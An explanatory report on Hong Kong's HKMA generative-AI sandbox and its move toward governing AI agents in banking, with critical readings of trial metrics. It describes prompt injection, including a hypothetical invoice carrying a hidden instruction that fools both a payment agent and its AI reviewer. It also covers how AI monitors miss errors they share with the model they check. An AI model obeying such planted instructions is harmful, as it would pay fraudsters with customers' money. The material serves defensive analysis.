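Another bank trained a model with seven billion parameters to find investment opportunities in financial news. A larger model wrote out its reasoning about each article, and the small one learned from these examples. The bank then used a language model to compare successive versions on 500 test articles. This model rated the third version above the second in over 70% of cases for logic, and in 69% for coverage of the relevant industries. The bank also calculated a "hit rate", using a large model's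 analysis as the reference. The trial is good evidence that a small model can imitate a large one at lower cost, but not that the investments would have made money.

The HKMA recommends using one language model to grade another's answers in bulk, a method known as "LLM as a judge". The grader scores each answer from 1 to 5 against a set of criteria, such as fairness and stereotyping, and gives a short reason. It can check far more answers than staff could, but it may miss the kinds of errors the other model makes, especially if both were trained on similar data. A bank would therefore be wise to have staff grade a sample as well.

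To test for bias, one bank asked its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute, such as the customer's age or gender. It masked the attribute in the answers and compared more than 500 results for wording, meaning, clarity and tone. Other banks could copy this test fairly easily and show the results to an examiner who asks about fairness. However, the test only detects different answers to the same question. It would not reveal that a chatbot handles pension questions badly for everyone, which would hurt older customers most.

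In another trial, on customer checks, a model classified whether a piece of information referred to the bank's customer or to somebody else. It could also answer "not sure", but it was poor at recognising doubtful cases because its training data included few of them. The bank had compliance staff review cases above a set threshold of uncertainty, and it used their decisions to improve the model. This takes less staff time than approving every output, but staff would miss errors where the model's uncertainty was below the threshold.

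### Guardrails and monitoring

Guardrails are controls on a model's inputs and outputs. A simple one is an instruction to answer only from the product information supplied, and to refer the customer to a hotline if the answer is not there. Banks also made chatbots cite the document and paragraph behind each answer, so a customer asking about the penalty for closing a deposit early could check the terms.

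One bank also made its model's answers less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. The bank suggested temperatures of about 0.1 to 0.3 for product enquiries. Lower temperatures make answers more consistent, but if the model has a fee wrong, it may give every customer the same wrong fee.

At another bank, product names and similar details in the training data confused the model. The bank solved this more neatly by training the model to write a placeholder, which software then filled in from a live database, so the model no longer had to memorize the details.

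The HKMA lists measures against four security risks. A bank can counter prompt injection, in which someone types instructions meant to override the bank's own, by keeping its instructions strictly separate from the customer's text and using a second model to screen for malicious requests. It can guard against leaks of sensitive information by limiting the data the model can access and running scanners that remove account numbers from a reply before the customer sees it. It can reject output that departs from a set format, to stop faulty output from causing problems in other systems, and pass low-confidence answers to staff to limit misinformation.

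Some of the guardrails look weaker. The HKMA describes a filter meant to prevent bias by rewriting a customer's question before the model receives it. In its example, the filter changes "an elderly retiree" to "an individual with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income", though the customer said nothing about risk or income. The filter has made the assumption about age that it was supposed to prevent, and the model cannot detect this from the rewritten question.

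Explainability is also difficult. One bank fine-tuned a model to assess loans to small businesses and required it to set out its reasoning in steps. In the HKMA's illustration, the first step compares revenue of HK$15 million with the HK$10 million minimum, and the next compares the debt coverage ratio of 1.4 with the required 1.2. A loan officer can check each step against the accounts, which is valuable even if the steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

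The HKMA advises banks to keep audit trails, repeat their evaluations as conditions change, and retrain models on fresh data. These steps are sensible, but the first trials ran only from early to mid-2025, too short a period to show whether a model stays reliable over several years.

### What the headline numbers measure

The HKMA highlighted these results from the first cohort:

- Banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30% to 80%.
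- Processing a memo took about five minutes instead of a day.
- Producing "high-quality outputs" took 60% less time than by hand.
- A fine-tuned model analysed all of a bank's case narratives, whereas traditional sampling covered only a fraction.
- Users rated 86% of outputs favourably.
- Users rated over 70% of generated credit assessments as valuable references.

The time savings are probably the most reliable of these, because a bank can time a task before and after adopting AI. But the HKMA does not say whether the five minutes includes a person checking the result. If an officer needs two hours to verify the memo, the bank still saves most of a day, but the saving is much smaller than it looks.

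The 86% is a share of outputs, not users, and the HKMA does not say how many of either there were. The figure also does not measure how often the outputs were wrong. A loan officer might reasonably call a credit assessment valuable because it gathers the right information in one place, even if one of the ratios is wrong. Finding the error rate would require checking the assessments against the borrowers' accounts. The other figure implies that up to 30% of the credit assessments were not valuable to users, and the bank needs staff who can tell which ones.

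Each bank chose its own measures, so the trials cannot be ranked or averaged. The results show that the tools can save time on some tasks and that staff often like the output, which is a good reason for further trials. The HKMA's statement that the first cohort had "conclusively demonstrated" generative AI's potential to transform banking is too strong.

Hang Seng tested automated fraud investigation on synthetic data, and over 90% of the information the model extracted matched the reference data, according to 信報財經新聞's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. Using synthetic data was a responsible way to protect customers, but real fraud reports may well be messier. A 90% match rate could also leave errors in many reports. If a report contained ten details and the model had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, only about 35% of reports would be free of errors. That share would be higher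 if errors clustered in a few difficult reports.

### Results from the second cohort

In October 2026, HSBC announced that it had successfully tested two tools in the sandbox. One uses generative AI to translate sign language, so that customers who need it can use banking services more directly, and the other detects deepfakes. The announcement, carried by Now Finance, gives no performance figures, so it is hard to know what HSBC means by "successfully". For the sign language tool, useful figures would include how often deaf customers understood the translation and got the service they wanted.

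Ping An Digital Bank tested a platform that examines customers' selfies during identity checks and flags faces that look forged or manipulated. The bank's press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026), reports a detection accuracy of over 96%. The bank developed the platform with a related company, OneConnect, which describes itself as an associate of the Ping An group.

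The release does not describe the test images or give a false-alarm rate, so the 96% is difficult to interpret. Suppose 10,000 people submit selfies and ten of the faces are fake. If the system is right 96% of the time for both real and fake faces, it will catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 400 genuine customers. Only about one alert in 40 would be a real fraud. If instead half the test images were fakes, a system could reach 96% overall while missing 8% of the fakes and flagging no real faces. A bank choosing a deepfake detector would need to know its separate error rates for real and fake faces.

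## Extending the rules and the sandbox to AI agents

Most of the tools in the first sandbox trials produced a draft or an answer, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent can take the next step itself, such as updating a customer's record or sending a payment. Lee Wan Sie, who directs AI governance and safety at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), argued in The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?* that banks must therefore define the limits of an agent's authority and decide how to govern it. The HKMA took up the same problem in 2026, and much of its work is still at the consultation stage.

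### What changes when AI acts

Suppose a company lets its bank's AI agent pay supplier invoices of up to HK$50,000, and the agent pays a convincing invoice for HK$48,000 from a fraudster. The company authorized the agent to pay invoices, but it never agreed to pay the fraudster. With an ordinary transfer, the bank could show that a company employee had confirmed the payee and the amount. Here it has only a general permission, perhaps months old, so it needs good records of which agent acted, what the agent was allowed to do and what information it used.

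Agents are also harder to supervise. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, IMDA noted that agents can take several steps in sequence without human involvement. If the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a day in six steps each, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step, checking every step would take 50 hours a day. The bank might instead ask staff to approve only payments that are unusually large or go to new payees. If there were 40 of these a day, one employee could spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours, but the other 960 payments would go through without human review.

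The HKMA's Arthur Yuen addressed this choice at a bankers' summit in September 2026. According to Hong Kong Commercial Daily, he said that AI had moved from assisting to acting, but that banks need not automate every process. How far they go should depend on the purpose of the process, its risks and the consequences of an error. He also said that people should lead, not merely take part. An employee who clicks "approve" a thousand times a day is only taking part, while one who sets the payment limit, decides which cases need approval and can stop the agent has a much better claim to be leading.

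Limits on an agent's authority will not catch every problem. IMDA pointed out that an agent can follow the prescribed steps, stay within its permissions and still treat people unfairly. A bank would have to look at the pattern of outcomes to notice the unfairness.

### Who answers for a mistake

In remarks about agentic AI in January 2026, Raymond Chan warned that the HKMA would never accept a bank blaming the machine. He said AI applications no longer merely assist but sometimes make decisions, The Standard reports. On 2 November, Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, applied the same principle to financial institutions generally. According to Now Finance, he said that agents may carry out tasks, but regulatory responsibility stays with the institution, and whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does.

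Both men were speaking at conferences, so their remarks are not rules. But the 2019 principles already make a bank's board accountable for all AI-driven decisions, so a bank would have little basis for arguing otherwise.

The principle does not settle when compensation is due or who is responsible for agents that the bank did not deploy. As with the loan chatbot's wrong answer, whether the company got its HK$48,000 back would depend largely on contract law. If a customer's shopping assistant, supplied by a technology company, paid the wrong merchant from her account, the bank would be responsible for its own payment controls, but Paul Chan's statement does not make clear who would be responsible for the assistant.

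None of this means the HKMA wants banks to avoid agents. Raymond Chan told them that "standing still is definitely not an option", and said his team had run experiments with several banks on agentic tools that analyse behavioural, digital and transactional signals. In *Response to Consultation*, fraud practitioner Stephen T similarly argued to the Financial Stability Board that criminals are adopting AI faster than most institutions, so declining to use it against fraud is itself a risk.

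### GenA.I. Sandbox++

On 5 March 2026 the HKMA and three other regulators invited the firms they supervise to join a larger sandbox. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) oversees securities firms, the Insurance Authority (IA) oversees insurers, and the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority (MPFA) oversees Hong Kong's compulsory pension schemes. Under the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026), these firms may apply:

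- banks and other authorized institutions
- securities and futures firms with an SFC licence
- insurers and licensed insurance brokers
- trustees and principal intermediaries of the compulsory pension schemes
- holders of stored value facility licences, such as e-wallet operators

Technology companies can take part only as partners of one of these firms. Computing power at Cyberport remains free, and each firm gets guidance from its own regulator. A project generally lasts six to eight months from when the selection is announced, including preparation and a final report to the regulator.

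The selection criteria resemble those of the earlier rounds, but the regulators put more weight on safety. A proposal's AI-specific risk controls are now a key factor, and every use case should include safety measures such as detecting bias, explaining outputs or monitoring them. "Fair use" now covers responsible and ethical use in general, as well as the use of shared computing power.

Admission to the sandbox does not mean a regulator endorses a product, and a firm that wants to launch one afterwards must follow its established procedures for new technology. The regulators want small, exploratory trials, and they suggest public, anonymised or synthetic data where appropriate. That is sensible, but it limits what a trial can prove about an agent. A test at Cyberport can show whether an agent picks the right account, but much less about how it copes with real merchants and with fraudsters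 who adapt to it.

The circular did not mention agents. Its examples included credit checks, deepfake detection and more personalised chatbots. Agentic AI had become the focus by 27 August, when the regulators announced the first cohort. They selected 36 use cases from nearly 100 proposals, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, according to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*. Academics from three local universities advised on the selection. The trials, due to start later in 2026, will cover whole processes, including opening accounts, making payments and handling insurance claims. On the usual timetable, the firms would finish their reports between late February and late April 2027.

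### Hang Seng's AI reviewer

The regulators also want this cohort to test how one AI system can oversee the actions of another, which extends the "AI versus AI" theme beyond checking text. Hang Seng plans to try two tools that divide the work differently.

In retail banking, it will test an "AI reviewer" that checks a chatbot's answer before the customer sees it. 信報財經新聞 reports that the bank hopes this will make answers more accurate, better in tone and more compliant. The reviewer could help with the difficulty of keeping a human in the loop for a live chatbot, because it can read every reply without making customers wait for an employee. In commercial banking, generative AI will check whether a company's information is genuine, flag risks and write a summary that auditors can examine, while a person will make the final decision on opening the account.

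The reviewer helps more if it makes different mistakes from the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. A reviewer that catches 90% of the errors would let 50 through. But if 200 of the errors come from a weakness both systems share, such as an outdated list of fees or the same misreading of a Cantonese phrase, the reviewer could miss all 200. If it does, and catches 90% of the other 300, then 230 wrong answers reach customers and its real catch rate is 54%. A bank that tested the reviewer only on errors its staff had made up might still measure 90%.

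Using models from different suppliers should reduce the overlap, but a separate source of facts would probably help more. For example, ordinary software could compare the fee in each answer with the bank's current price list. The sample that staff grade should include answers the reviewer approved, because the shared errors will be among them.

The stakes are higher with agents. A fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice, telling any AI that reads it to treat the supplier as verified. If the AI reviewing the agent's work reads the same invoice, the instruction could fool both systems. A fixed payment limit, enforced by software that does not read the invoice, would still hold.

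### The ART framework

The HKMA published its ART framework on 15 October 2026, as it announced the end of technical testing in the second bank cohort. More than 60% of that cohort's use cases explored agentic AI, according to China News Service. Yuen called the move from generative to agentic AI an important new stage for banks and said the framework gives them a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly. He spoke of clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight, which correspond roughly to the three words behind the initials. For the invoice agent, they might mean the following:

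- **Accountability:** The bank names the manager who sets the agent's limits and the team that investigates a wrong payment.
- **Resilience:** Staff can stop the agent quickly and pay urgent invoices by hand.
- **Trust:** People review how the agent behaves and can overrule it, so that the company has good reason to rely on it.

These are illustrations and not the HKMA's requirements. Much of their substance is already in the 2019 principles, which cover accountability and fallback arrangements.

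The overlap suggests that ART adds to the earlier circulars rather than replacing them, though its exact standing is less certain. Until the HKMA says otherwise, a bank would be wise to keep following the 2019 and 2024 circulars, which contain the detailed expectations, and to treat ART as a way of organising those expectations.

### The discussion paper and Project SAGE

In the October announcement, the HKMA also said a coming discussion paper could cover a registry of material AI agents, but it did not announce a requirement to keep one, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). A registry could help with what IMDA calls "agent sprawl", in which an organization deploys more and more agents without central oversight. It would give a bank a record of the agents it may need to suspend.

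The HKMA released the *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* for industry comment in November. The paper gives the HKMA's preliminary views and does not create, change or interpret obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas. The HKMA's proposals include telling customers about the use of agents, giving them human assistance and review, keeping human oversight meaningful, and making agents' actions traceable.

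Thornhill tests these ideas on an invented loan applicant, Mei Lau, who earns a salary of HK$24,000 a month and another HK$6,000 from a contract for services. The loan requires HK$30,000 of eligible income. In one version, the agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. The notice names the excluded income, she explains what it is, and a human reviewer withdraws the reason for refusal, without anyone needing to look inside the model.

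In the other version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank excludes contracts that can be ended with less than 90 days' notice, and hers can be ended with 30. She asks why that rule should reduce the income to zero, and the reviewer has no documented reason to give her. Thornhill recommends that banks record separately whether they have resolved the objection, whether the original ground stands and what the final decision is.

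The second dispute could arise just as easily if a clerk applied the rule. But a clerk might notice that the result looks harsh and ask a manager about it, whereas an agent may apply the rule to thousands of people before anyone questions the result. Thornhill's proposal would at least leave a record of their objections. The response reports no trial of the proposal at a bank and no estimate of its cost.

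On 2 November the HKMA also launched Project SAGE, short for Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement, and set up an expert group drawn from finance, technology, professional services and universities. EconoTimes lists personal shopping and payments, corporate purchasing and treasury work, and payments between machines as possible uses. The HKMA presented these as subjects for study and did not announce any live service.

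The project will examine how to verify an agent's identity and authority, how to connect systems from different providers, and which legal and regulatory frameworks should apply. For the shopping assistant, a bank might need to confirm which agent is asking for payment, that the customer gave it permission and has not withdrawn it, and that the purchase is within her limits. Even if these checks worked perfectly, the customer could still authorize a fraudulent agent, or a genuine agent could buy from a fake shop.

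The SFC may issue its own guidance. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, said in September that it was considering whether firms needed more help applying existing principles to agentic AI, Hong Kong China News Agency reported. If it does issue guidance, a bank that sells investments could have to follow two sets for the same agent.

### The difficulty for smaller banks

*Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry has welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Chris Yip, who manages financial crime compliance at Bank of China (Hong Kong), said in January that agentic AI saves time and resources but makes it more important to find people who understand how the models work. The concern about smaller banks is plausible, since a bank with a handful of model specialists will surely find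 this harder than Bank of China (Hong Kong), one of the city's largest banks.

This is in tension with the HKMA's expectation that agentic AI will appeal to smaller banks because it offers a quick return. A small bank that buys an agent from a supplier cannot pass on its regulatory responsibility. It could start with agents that only gather documents, because their mistakes are easier to reverse, and wait to use agents for payments until it has staff who can test and challenge the system.
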